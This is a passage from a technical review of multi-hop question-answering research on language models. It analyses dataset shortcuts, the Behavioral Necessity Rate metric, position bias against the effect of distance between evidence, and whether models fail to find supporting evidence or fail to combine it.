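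MuSiQue also has a stricter version, which gives each question a second context that lacks the answer to one of its hops. A model must recognise which context is sufficient, as in the earlier HotpotQA test. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on this version.

A high score for recognising incomplete evidence doesn't establish that a model followed the chain, because altering the evidence can leave other clues. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) deleted a hop from MuSiQue contexts, and a classifier that used only surface features such as word overlap and length could tell the altered contexts from the originals with an AUC of 0.922. They also broke chains in HotpotQA by changing the bridge entity's name in one paragraph. A language model that only rated how probable each passage was, one passage at a time, detected the change with an AUC of 0.997.

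### Removing the first document

A simpler test is to remove a supporting document and ask the same question again. If the answer stays correct, the model didn't need that document. Huang and colleagues did this with the first-hop document in MuSiQue. They also asked each model the first-hop question without any text, to identify the cases where it could already answer correctly.

These are Qwen2.5 7B's accuracies on questions where it did not know the first hop, in percent, before and after the removal.

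| Setting | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 63.9 → 36.2 | 57.7 → 54.4 | 56.2 → 57.2 |
| Fine-tuned, two-way mask | 70.9 → 37.7 | 57.0 → 55.7 | 64.9 → 61.7 |
| No fine-tuning, direct answer | 26.0 → 20.8 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 29.7 → 28.8 |
| No fine-tuning, written reasoning | 40.3 → 14.8 | 38.5 → 27.1 | 24.3 → 24.3 |

Removing the first document lowered the fine-tuned model's score on two-hop questions by 27.7 points, so the model often did depend on that document. It still answered 36.2% of the questions correctly, even though it apparently could neither find the missing fact in the text nor recall it. On four-hop questions, removing the document made no real difference.

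The question about the currency used where Billy Giles died suggests how this can happen. If the document about his death is removed, the documents about Belfast and the pound sterling remain, and a model can start from those to find a currency. Longer chains have more documents left after the first is removed.

Memory also accounts for some of the surviving answers. When the fine-tuned model had the first-hop fact in memory, its accuracy on two-hop questions fell only from 57.5% to 52.2%. The model may be correctly combining a fact from memory with one from the text, but it isn't combining two parts of the text.

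Writing out the reasoning seems to have made the untuned model more dependent on the first document, since its accuracy on two-hop questions fell by almost two thirds. Such a drop would be expected if the model started to follow the chain but couldn't complete it. The fine-tuned model scored higher but was also less affected by missing evidence, which is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning taught it mainly to connect documents.

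The experiment has one obvious gap. It removes only the first document, so it can't show whether the later hops were necessary.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, filled this gap in September 2026 by removing each supporting piece in turn. Their measure, the *Behavioral Necessity Rate* or BNR, is the share of removals that cost a model an answer it would otherwise have got right:

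$$\text{BNR} = \frac{1}{|I^+|} \sum_{i \in I^+} \frac{1}{|H_i|} \sum_{h \in H_i} (1 - D_{ih})$$

*I*⁺ is the set of questions the model answers correctly with the full text, and *H*ᵢ is the set of supporting pieces for question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers correctly without piece *h*, and 0 otherwise. The inner sum averages over the pieces of one question, so questions with longer chains don't count for more.

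Suppose a model answers three two-hop questions correctly with the full text. It gets the first question wrong whichever document is removed, so that question has a value of 1. It gets the second wrong only when the document containing the answer is removed, so that question has a value of 0.5. It gets the third right whichever document is removed, so that question has a value of 0. The BNR is (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or 50%. The calculation excludes any question the model got wrong with the full text.

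Deleting text might lower a model's performance for reasons other than missing evidence, for example by disrupting a passage. Tao and colleagues therefore ran a *control deletion*, which removes a similar amount of background text and leaves all the supporting pieces in place. On MuSiQue, the amounts removed in the control and evidence deletions differed by no more than five tokens or 5%, whichever was larger. The control does not match the position of the deleted text.

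The audit covered 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of four other datasets. Two of those four, FalseCoTQA and Plausible Distractors, add misleading chains of evidence to existing questions. The three models tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, were told to give only the answer. The table shows percentages averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, control deletion | Accuracy, one supporting piece removed |
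|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The control deletion hardly affects accuracy on the three standard datasets, so the losses in the last column come from missing evidence. But those losses are small. On HotpotQA, a correct answer stays correct after about five out of six removals. The three models have similar rates, which range from 25.2% to 28.9% on MuSiQue.

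Single-document shortcuts can't explain rates this low. A model that relied only on the document containing the answer would lose every two-hop answer when that document was removed, so its BNR on two-hop questions would be 50%. Its BNR on the MuSiQue sample, which mixes two-, three- and four-hop questions, would be about 41%. The measured BNR is 27.4%, so current models often still give the right answer without the document that contains it.

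When a model still answers correctly without the supporting sentences that were removed, the most likely reason is that it remembers the fact, since the datasets use Wikipedia facts that large models have probably seen in training. The remaining text may also repeat the fact. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Tao and colleagues removed only the marked supporting sentences of one article and left the rest of its paragraph. The audit doesn't measure how much memory and repetition each contributed.

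### Making every hop necessary

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions to rule out these ways of answering. They first gave the people, works and places in each question invented names, so that a model couldn't recall the answer. In their example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, the manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. They kept the original passages as background and added the new facts to the passages that held the original evidence.

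They also split some facts across two sentences. For example, one sentence might list the manuscript *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of a catalogue, and another might give Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7, so a reader needs both to learn that the museum displays the manuscript.

Finally, they added complete competing paths. Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is at West Museum. A model that only looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two. To choose correctly, it has to use the fact that the question is about the son.

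Sentence 4 of the bell passage, about Jonas Reck, has much the same effect.

Tao and colleagues used two kinds of competing path. A *strict* path departs from the question only at the hop under test and satisfies every later requirement, while a *flexible* path may also depart at a later hop. They kept a question only if every hop had at least one complete strict path. Models wrote much of the added text, and automatic and model-based checks screened for missing facts, ambiguous names and unintended correct answers. Tao and colleagues finalized the dataset before testing what happened when evidence was missing, so they could not select questions for a high BNR. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions, and the other two each had a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing.

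The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%, depending on the model, so the questions became harder but remained answerable. BNR rose just as much on the questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, so the rise isn't a result of comparing different sets of questions. The models kept about 90% or more of their correct answers after a control deletion, compared with about 6% after losing a supporting paragraph, so they hadn't become fragile in general.

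An experiment on 73 of the questions separates the contributions of the changes. The figures are averages for the same three models, in percent.

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, full text | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and rewritten evidence | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible competing paths | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict competing paths | 87.9 | 86.8 |
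| The same, with both kinds | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Invented names and rewritten evidence more than doubled the BNR while accuracy barely changed. Part of this increase is automatic, because the model should always fail to give an invented name once the paragraph containing it is removed. That alone gives a BNR of about 41% for this mix of questions. For the second row to reach 57.9%, removing one of the other supporting paragraphs must have mattered only about 29% of the time. With both kinds of competing path, the same calculation gives about 85%. So invented names mostly make the last supporting paragraph necessary, while the competing paths are the main reason the earlier ones are necessary.

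When models got a rebuilt question wrong, they gave the exact answer from a competing path in 64% to 70% of cases. This suggests that many errors come from accepting a path that doesn't quite satisfy the question.

As Tao and colleagues acknowledge, BNR measures whether a model still answers correctly after a hop is deleted, not whether it internally used that hop. A low rate may understate how much a model combines documents, because the model may use both when it has them and answer from memory when one is removed. The high rates on the rebuilt questions are easier to interpret, because a model that had ignored the removed text would have been unlikely to change a correct answer. But they don't show how the model connected the facts. Most of the rates also come from a single run per condition, and the invented chains don't cover the full variety of real questions.

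### How shortcuts flatten a distance curve

The obvious way to test whether distance does harm is to move the supporting pieces apart and plot accuracy against distance. Shortcuts make such a curve flatter. Suppose a model can answer a share *s* of the questions without combining anything, at any distance, and answers the rest with accuracy *c*(*d*) when the pieces are *d* apart. The measured accuracy is

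$$A(d) = s + (1 - s)\,c(d)$$

Any drop in *c* therefore lowers *A* by only 1 − *s* times as much. If *s* is 0.6 and *c* falls 40 points, from 0.9 to 0.5, the measured accuracy falls only 16 points, from 0.96 to 0.80.

The REALHOP audit gives a rough idea of how far accuracy could fall as supporting sentences move farther apart. For the three models it tested, removing a supporting piece lowered accuracy by an average of 22.0 points on MuSiQue, 14.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 11.5 on HotpotQA. If distance only made a model overlook one of the pieces, and overlooking a piece had the same effect as removing it, accuracy should fall by about that much at most. A 5-point drop on HotpotQA would then be more than two fifths of the largest possible effect, although the model might look robust to distance on a graph.

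Accuracy can also fall with distance for a reason unrelated to combining evidence. Moving documents apart often changes the position of the one that contains the answer, and a model that reads only that document may do worse in the new position.

Researchers now often screen their questions, some more strictly than others. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) discards questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro answers without any text, but acknowledges that other models may not need the text for the remaining questions. This screen removes many questions that a model can answer from memory, but leaves those it can answer from part of the evidence. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) filters its training questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue to remove those with shortcuts that rely on a single piece of evidence. For an experiment on distance, a stricter screen would keep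 only the questions that the model under test answers correctly with all the supporting pieces but fails to answer correctly when any one is missing.

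## Does accuracy fall because the supporting sentences are far apart?

Moving two documents further apart in an input of fixed length always changes the position of at least one of them. Language models use information better in some positions than in others (*position bias*), so accuracy could fall after such a move because of the greater distance or because of the new position. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about whether distance or position matters, and differences in their experimental designs explain much of the disagreement.

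### One fact in the middle of the input

The best-known measurement of position bias comes from questions that need only one document. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they put one Wikipedia passage containing the answer among distractors that a search program had ranked as relevant, and varied the answer passage's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, slightly more than when the answer passage came tenth.

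Even in 2023, this U-shaped pattern varied between models. Claude 1.3's accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% wherever the passage was. The smallest Llama 2 model was more accurate only when the passage was near the end of the input, while the two larger ones were more accurate when it was near either end.

Later work has found that the pattern also depends on how much of the context window the input fills. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports that models do worst on information in the middle when the input fills no more than about half of the window. In fuller windows, models tend to do better the closer the information is to the end. Training data matters too. *LongCrafter* (2026) compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on different datasets. The versions trained on LongCrafter's own data retrieved evidence almost perfectly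 from every position. Others got worse as the evidence moved later in the input, with one Llama version falling to about 71% and one Qwen version to about 40%.

When a model uses information best at the start and end of its input, this position bias can hide a drop in accuracy caused by distance, because the two positions farthest apart are also the best ones. The bias can also cause a drop that looks like an effect of distance. If one document stays at the end while the other moves away from it, the second document enters the middle, where the model is less accurate.

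### Adjacent and separated documents

Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, concluded that accuracy falls when the supporting documents are farther apart. They gave models 20 documents per question from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. For two-hop questions, they placed the two supporting documents next to each other in five pairs of positions (1 and 2, 5 and 6, 10 and 11, 15 and 16, 19 and 20) and apart in four (1 and 5, 5 and 10, 10 and 15, 15 and 20). They counted an answer as correct if the output contained the reference answer.

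GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B generally did better when the documents were adjacent. The third model, a version of Llama 2 without instruction training, answered so few questions (3.1% at best on HotpotQA with full documents) that its results are little evidence about distance. All three models are now old.

The adjacent placements have an advantage unrelated to distance, though, because four of their ten document slots are at the edges of the input (positions 1, 2, 19 and 20), compared with two of the eight slots in the separated placements. Comparing each separated pair with the adjacent pairs at nearly the same positions removes most of this advantage. For example, if distance doesn't matter, the pair at 5 and 10 should score about as well as the average of the pair at 5 and 6 and the pair at 10 and 11. The last two columns of this table give the results of this comparison, calculated from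 the published accuracies, first for all four separated pairs and then for only the two well away from the edges. All figures are for two-hop questions, in percent or percentage points.

| Model and dataset | Adjacent | Separated | Loss | Loss, positions matched | Loss, matched and away from edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 73.2 | 71.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.3 | 59.4 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
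| GPT-3.5, MuSiQue | 47.5 | 44.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| MPT, HotpotQA | 49.3 | 42.2 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| MPT, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.6 | 28.9 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| MPT, MuSiQue | 26.6 | 23.9 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Separating the documents by four or five places lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1 to 3 points, while moving an adjacent pair on MuSiQue from positions 1 and 2 to positions 10 and 11 lowered it by 15 points. The last column is probably the fairer estimate, because accuracy changes steeply near the edges, which makes the matching there less exact.

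MPT's loss on HotpotQA is much larger, and the reason is unclear. GPT-3.5 could answer 40.6% of the HotpotQA questions without any documents, compared with 14.9% for MPT, and questions answered from memory don't show the effect of distance. But if the whole loss fell on the remaining questions, the matched losses on those questions would still be 2.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 7.3 for MPT. MPT also uses ALiBi, the position encoding that penalises attention to distant tokens. That would fit the HotpotQA result, but then the loss should have been at least as large on MuSiQue, where the documents are longer (85 words on average, against 69).

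Baker and colleagues also tried two possible remedies, one of which was *chain-of-thought prompting*, where the prompt includes examples and an instruction to write out the reasoning. With GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy on all three datasets but left the difference in accuracy between adjacent and separated documents almost unchanged on two of them (2.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA). On MuSiQue, the difference fell from 3.0 points to 1.6. With MPT, it fell from 7.0 to 3.5 points on HotpotQA but grew on the other two datasets.

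The other remedy was to shorten every document, either to a summary or to a list of short factual statements. Summaries reduced the average HotpotQA document from 69 words to 29. They also made GPT-3.5 less sensitive to position, as the gap between its best and worst adjacent placements fell from 5.6 points to 2.4. But its average accuracy with adjacent documents dropped from 73.2% to 59.7%, probably because the summaries left out facts needed to answer the questions.

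The summaries more than halved the number of words between separated documents, but the difference between adjacent and separated placements only fell from 1.9 points to 1.7. If the amount of text in between were responsible, the difference should have shrunk much more. This suggests that having other text in between matters more than how much there is, though the evidence is weak because so many answers were lost for other reasons.

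Huang and colleagues varied the distance in smaller steps. They put the gold documents in the order of the reasoning and inserted zero to five distractors between consecutive gold documents. The last gold document was always at the end of the input. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B without fine-tuning generally fell as the gaps grew, while the fine-tuned versions were less affected. The pattern was similar on 2WikiMultiHopQA with ten shorter documents. The results appear only as curves, so the size of the drop is hard to state exactly.

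This design changes position along with distance. With 20 documents and no distractors in between, all the gold documents are together at the end. With five distractors between each pair, the gold documents are at positions 14 and 20 for a two-hop question, 8, 14 and 20 for a three-hop question, and 2, 8, 14 and 20 for a four-hop question. Most of these changes move documents from the end of the input, which Qwen2.5 seems to favour, towards or into the middle.

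Huang and colleagues attribute the high accuracy without gaps partly to models' bias toward the edges of the input. They also found that fine-tuning reduced both the effect of the gaps and the benefit of having the documents at the end. A weaker bias would explain both changes, so their experiment doesn't show that distance itself had an effect.

### Relevant items scattered through 32,000 tokens

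Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, tried to control for position. Their benchmark, LongPiBench, hides ten relevant items in each input. In one task, the input is a long table of people and the model has to list every row with a given country. The items are either adjacent or separated by equal gaps, in 16 steps. For an input of *L* tokens, the gap at step *l* is

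$$\text{gap} = \frac{L}{9} \times \frac{l-1}{15}$$

The inputs had 32,000 tokens, so the gap is zero at the first step, about 240 tokens at the second and about 3,600 at the last, where the rows span the whole input. Tian and colleagues chose the position of the first row at random so that, on average, a tight cluster of rows was no closer to the start or end of the input than a scattered set. The table shows *recall*, the percentage of the ten rows that each model listed.

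| Model | Adjacent | Gaps of 240 tokens | Gaps of 1,900 tokens | Gaps of 3,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100.0 | 84.5 | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 100.0 | 74.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100.0 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100.0 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100.0 | 81.0 | 67.0 | 83.0 |

For most of the models, nearly all the accuracy loss occurs as soon as the rows are no longer adjacent, and making the gaps fifteen times longer adds little. Gemini's accuracy instead falls gradually over the first few steps. When Tian and colleagues kept the rows together and moved the whole group through the input, GPT-4o mini's accuracy never fell below 96%, so position bias can't explain its loss when the rows are separated.

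The effect appears at the smallest gap and then levels off, which looks more like a benefit of adjacency than a harm from distance. A model can copy ten consecutive rows as a single block but has to find scattered rows one by one. The task also doesn't require combining the rows, and the model can recognise each row from the question alone, which isn't true of the sentence about where Edda Voss grew up.

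Larger models lost less when the rows were scattered. The average loss across all the separated steps was 50 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 26 for Qwen2.5 72B, though Tian and colleagues describe the improvement as minor. The position of the question also mattered. GPT-4o mini's average recall for separated rows was 56% when the question came only after the table and 80% when it came both before and after. The left-to-right mask probably explains the difference, because it prevents the model from using a later question when it processes the rows.

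Spacing had much weaker effects on the other two tasks. When models had to pick out ten relevant Wikipedia documents, GPT-4o mini's recall was 100% with adjacent documents and at least 95% at every other spacing. The third task, writing code from scattered documentation, comes closest to requiring models to combine information. GPT-4o mini passed 54.6% of the tests with adjacent entries and 54.8% with the widest spacing. At intermediate spacings, its score ranged from 41.6% to 68.9% with no clear trend. Much of that variation may be chance, because the benchmark has only 55 examples across all three tasks for each combination of length and placement.

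*Lost-in-Distance* (2024) tested tasks that do require a comparison, such as finding the connections that two members of a network have in common. The model has to look up both members' connections, which may be far apart in the input. Llama 3 and GPT-4 did worse the further apart this information was, and the paper models this effect together with the effect of information being in the middle of the input. This is better evidence that distance lowers accuracy than the table task is. Still, matching two lists of connections differs from following a chain in which the reader needs one document to know what to look for in the next.

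### Distance within and between blocks

In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier argue that what matters is the position of the gold documents (those needed to answer the question), rather than the distance between them. They gave models 18 documents, two of them gold, and for their analysis divided the input into three unmarked blocks of six (beginning, middle and tail).

Their *Spread Test* keeps both gold documents in one block. One is always first in the block, and the other comes one to five places later. The *Cross Test* puts the gold documents in different blocks but at the same place in each, such as third in the beginning block and third in the middle block. They are then six places apart if the blocks are neighbours, and twelve if the blocks are the beginning and the tail.

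The main result comes from the Spread Test, which used 1,246 two-hop MuSiQue questions. Averaged over the models, accuracy varied by 1.87 points with the distance between the two documents inside a block, and by 8.31 points with the block they were in. Ministral 8B lost 14.75 points when both documents moved from the beginning to the tail. In the Cross Test, Qwen2.5 14B scored 29.12% with one document in the beginning and the other in the tail, and 27.66% with one in the middle and the other in the tail, although the first pair was twice as far apart.

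Position mattered much less on NeoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented news events. NeoQA's distractors came from the same invented story as the gold documents. When Zhang and colleagues replaced these distractors with articles from other stories, Qwen2.5 7B answered 62.3% of questions correctly with the gold documents at the beginning and 58.5% with them at the end.

One weakness of comparing 1.87 with 8.31 points is that the Spread Test covers gaps of only one to five places. The appendix gives more detail for the 2WikiMultiHopQA tests, listing accuracy for individual placements. This table shows those figures averaged over five models, with one gold document always first in the input. *Compositional* questions are ordinary bridge questions, and *inference* questions are the ones with an unstated step.

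| Position of the other gold document | Distance | Block | Compositional | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Beginning | 37.8 | 26.1 |
| 4 | 3 | Beginning | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| 6 | 5 | Beginning | 35.6 | 19.3 |
| 7 | 6 | Middle | 35.0 | 18.8 |
| 13 | 12 | Tail | 34.0 | 16.3 |

Accuracy does not jump here between positions 6 and 7, where the document enters a new block, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as changing in steps from block to block. On inference questions, most of the loss occurs inside the beginning block, where Ministral 8B's accuracy fell from 31.7% to 20.7% as the distance grew from one place to five.

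Accuracy also changes when the gold documents stay six places apart and in the same two blocks but move within those blocks. Average accuracy on compositional questions was 35.0% with the gold documents at positions 1 and 7, 28.5% at positions 4 and 10, and 26.8% at positions 6 and 12. These models seem to favour the very start of the input, and the beginning block scores well in the Spread Test partly because one gold document is always in the first position.

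We can use the same figures to vary the distance while keeping the positions fixed. Documents at positions 1 and 4 are three apart, as are those at 7 and 10. Pairing 1 with 7 and 4 with 10 uses the same four positions, but the documents in each pair are six apart. If only position matters, and each document contributes to accuracy separately, the two sets of pairs should have the same average accuracy. These are the calculated averages for the five models.

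| Positions used | Distances compared | Compositional | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | 3 and 6 | 31.8 and 31.7 | 15.3 and 14.6 |
| 1, 4, 13, 16 | 3 and 12 | 30.9 and 30.7 | 14.4 and 13.1 |
| 7, 10, 13, 16 | 3 and 6 | 26.3 and 25.9 | 8.4 and 8.4 |

Increasing the distance between the two supporting documents from three places to twelve lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on compositional questions and 1.3 points on inference questions. Even the 1.3-point drop may not be an effect of distance. If a model needs both documents, and its chance of finding both is the product of its chances of finding each, the short-distance pairs have a small advantage because they pair the two best positions with each other.

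This comparison leaves out adjacent documents because the appendix has no matching pairs for them. The middle block allows a rough estimate, since position matters less there. Accuracy on both kinds of question was about 0.7 points lower at a distance of three than for adjacent documents, and 1.3 points lower at a distance of five. These drops are close to the 1 to 3 points that GPT-3.5 lost in the experiment by Baker and colleagues.

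The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the documents' position in the input can change accuracy by 8 points or more, while separating adjacent documents usually lowers it by a few points at most. Once documents are apart, moving them farther apart makes little difference, at least in inputs of about 20 short documents. MPT's results on HotpotQA are an exception.

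### Is a chain only as good as its worst-placed document?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that accuracy depends on the gold document in the worse position, which they call the "Weakest Link Effect". On MuSiQue, for example, Ministral 8B scored 29.71% with both documents at the beginning, 18.67% with both in the middle and 21.54% with one in each position. They point out that the last score is below the 24.19% average of the other two and close to the lower one.

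The average is not the right benchmark, because a model that needs both documents should fall below it even if no weakest-link effect exists. Suppose the model finds a document at the beginning with probability *p*_B and one in the middle with probability *p*_M, independently, and then combines them correctly with probability *s*. The three accuracies are

$$A_{BB} = s\,p_B^2, \qquad A_{MM} = s\,p_M^2, \qquad A_{BM} = s\,p_B\,p_M = \sqrt{A_{BB}\,A_{MM}}$$

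For Ministral, this calculation predicts 23.6% for the split placement. The measured score is 21.54%, which is 2.0 points below the prediction and 2.9 points above the score for the middle block. It falls between the values the two explanations predict, slightly closer to the one for independent chances.

Part of the remaining 2.0 points probably comes from how the tests place the gold documents. In the Spread Test, one of the gold documents in the beginning block is always the first document of the input. In the Cross Test, a gold document comes first in only one of the six placements. The beginning-block score is therefore too high to be a fair baseline for the split placements, and the prediction of 23.6% is also too high.

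The 2WikiMultiHopQA results contradict a strict version of the claim, in which accuracy depends only on the worse-placed gold document. On compositional questions, the five models averaged 35.0% with the gold documents at positions 1 and 7, and 34.0% at positions 1 and 13. If the strict version were true, they would average at least 34% at positions 7 and 13, but they averaged 26.2%. On inference questions, the corresponding averages were 18.8%, 16.3% and 9.0%. Moving a document from a good position to a bad one lowers accuracy even when the other document is already badly placed, as we would expect if the models had an independent chance of finding each document.

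The appendix also compares the score for each split placement with the average score of the two blocks and with the score of the weaker block. In 17 of the 20 cases on 2WikiMultiHopQA that involve the beginning block, the split score is closer to the average than to the weaker block's score, though a few of these are almost ties.

Other results fit neither explanation well. On 600 MuSiQue questions, Qwen2.5 32B scored 38.2% with both documents at the beginning, 32.0% with both in the middle and 30.5% when they were split. Separating the documents could have lowered the split score below the other two, but so could losing the advantage of the first position, or chance. For four-hop questions with three documents at the beginning and one in the middle, assuming independent chances gives a prediction of 31.9% for Qwen2.5 14B, which scored 31.6%. The prediction for Qwen3 8B is 36.9%, but it scored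 32.6%, closer to its 30.6% with all four documents in the middle.

A badly placed document clearly lowers accuracy, and a well-placed one doesn't make up for it. Most of the figures are consistent with the model simply needing both documents, without a further rule that the worse position alone determines accuracy.

### Separating distance from position

Errors are also associated with distance in long real documents. *DocScope* (2026) reports that accuracy drops substantially when the pages with the evidence have larger gaps between them. *Beyond Context Length* likewise associates lower accuracy with greater *evidence dispersion*, the share of all non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. These results can't establish that distance causes the errors, because questions that draw on distant pages may also be harder in other ways, and neither study moved the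 pages to test the effect of distance alone.

An experiment that does move the documents has to deal with a mathematical obstacle. Suppose the first-hop document is at position *i* and the second-hop document at position *j*, and that accuracy, on a suitable scale, is a sum of two position effects and a distance effect:

$$A(i,j) = f_1(i) + f_2(j) + g(|i-j|)$$

If the first-hop document always comes first, the distance is *j* − *i*, and a steady loss of *c* points per place is *g* = −*c*(*j* − *i*) = *ci* − *cj*. Each term depends on the position of only one document. The same results would therefore appear if distance had no effect, but accuracy was higher when the first-hop document came later in the input and the other document came earlier. Testing more questions in this order can't distinguish the two explanations.

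The experiment therefore needs both orders, with the first-hop document before the other in some trials and after it in others. Since order can also affect accuracy, especially in fine-tuned models, the analysis has to estimate its effect separately. The fixed-position calculations above and the argument from positions 1, 7 and 13 avoid this problem only by assuming that both gold documents are equally sensitive to position. The published figures can't confirm that assumption.

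The placements should include adjacent documents, very small gaps and gaps across most of the input. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy that occurs only when the documents stop being adjacent would look like a steady effect of distance. Varying the length of the documents in between separately from their number would also help. An input of 20 documents allows 380 ordered placements of two gold documents, but a balanced selection would be enough if every position occurred equally often at short and long distances.

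A test of whether distance lowers accuracy has to keep the rest of the input constant, as Zhang and colleagues did by keeping the distractors in a fixed order. Answering the questions should also require both documents, as it nearly always does for the MuSiQue questions rebuilt by Tao and colleagues.

Detecting an effect of one or two points also requires many questions. If one answer in ten switches between right and wrong when the placement changes, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points with 1,246 questions and 0.5 points with 4,000. Averaging over several placements would reduce it further.

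*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) has part of such a design. It combines four input lengths, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with four levels of distractor similarity and four types of reasoning, and places the evidence at the front, in the middle, at the end or scattered. But "scattered" is a single condition, so it can't show how accuracy changes with distance. A larger version with 3,200 samples divides the input into ten positions but doesn't vary the distance between pieces of evidence. Adding several distances at each position, in both orders, would separate the effects of position and distance.

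## Do models fail to find the second sentence or fail to connect it?

A model that answers "Lund" to the question about the bell could have gone wrong in two ways, and the answer alone does not show which. In a *recognition failure*, the model does not pick out a supporting sentence in its input, such as sentence 1. In a *synthesis failure*, it picks out sentences 1 and 6 but does not combine them correctly.

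Failures to find the second sentence and failures to connect it are especially hard to separate in bridge questions, because a reader has to connect Voss with the bell before finding sentence 6.

### Telling the model where to look

In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier tested for recognition failures by giving models the numbers of the two gold documents. They told the models in the prompt that the answer was in those documents and to use them as the main reference. The input still contained all 18 documents from the tests of position and distance. If models fail because they overlook documents, this instruction should help most where they overlook them most often.

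This table shows how many percentage points the instruction added on MuSiQue, depending on which block of the input held both gold documents.

| Model | Beginning | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.7 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 12.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking mode | 2.6 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

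These gains are all statistically significant. But on NeoQA, where position already mattered much less, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 6.4 points, and several could be due to chance.

The instruction also shortens the search, which may make the documents easier to combine, so Zhang and colleagues treat the gains as an upper bound on the harm from recognition failures. Part of the gain may also come from fewer refusals, because the prompt let a model declare a question unanswerable and the instruction stated that an answer existed.

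Zhang and colleagues also gave models misleading instructions that named distractors. These lowered accuracy on MuSiQue but did little harm on NeoQA. They argue this is because a MuSiQue chain breaks if the model misses the first document, whereas a NeoQA question often needs two facts that the model can look up separately, such as two dates. But NeoQA is also multiple-choice, and they acknowledge that the answer options may guide a model to the right text.

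The most informative version named one gold document and one distractor. These are Qwen2.5 32B's percentage scores on 600 MuSiQue questions, with the gold documents in two different blocks.

| Documents named | Beginning and middle | Beginning and tail | Middle and tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| Both gold documents | 46.7 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| One gold document, one distractor | 35.8 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
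| Two distractors | 14.0 | 25.2 | 27.5 |

Naming one gold document helped even though the other name was wrong. The gain was about as large as a simple recognition account predicts. If the model has to find both documents independently, and always finds a document that is named, then naming one should give roughly the geometric mean of the first two rows, which is between 37% and 38% in each column. The match may be partly luck, because this calculation ignores the harm from a wrong name, which the last row shows can be large.

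The correct instruction shifted attention towards the gold documents in Qwen2.5 7B, similarly across attention heads and most strongly in the deep layers. Zhang and colleagues take this to confirm that a lack of attention caused the failures, but it is weaker evidence than the accuracy gains. They measured attention on 100 examples that the model answered correctly with the instruction, giving priority to those it had got wrong without it. The gold documents were also the first two in the input, where these models overlook the least. A prompt that names two documents would probably draw attention to them even if the model had not overlooked them before.

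### Taking the distractors away

A model has almost nothing to search when its input contains only the gold documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.45% on two-hop MuSiQue questions in this setting, but averaged 23.28% with 18 documents. The table shows this loss alongside the effect of naming the gold documents. The scores with 18 documents are averages over the three blocks. Most of these averages, and the shares in the last column, were calculated from the published results.

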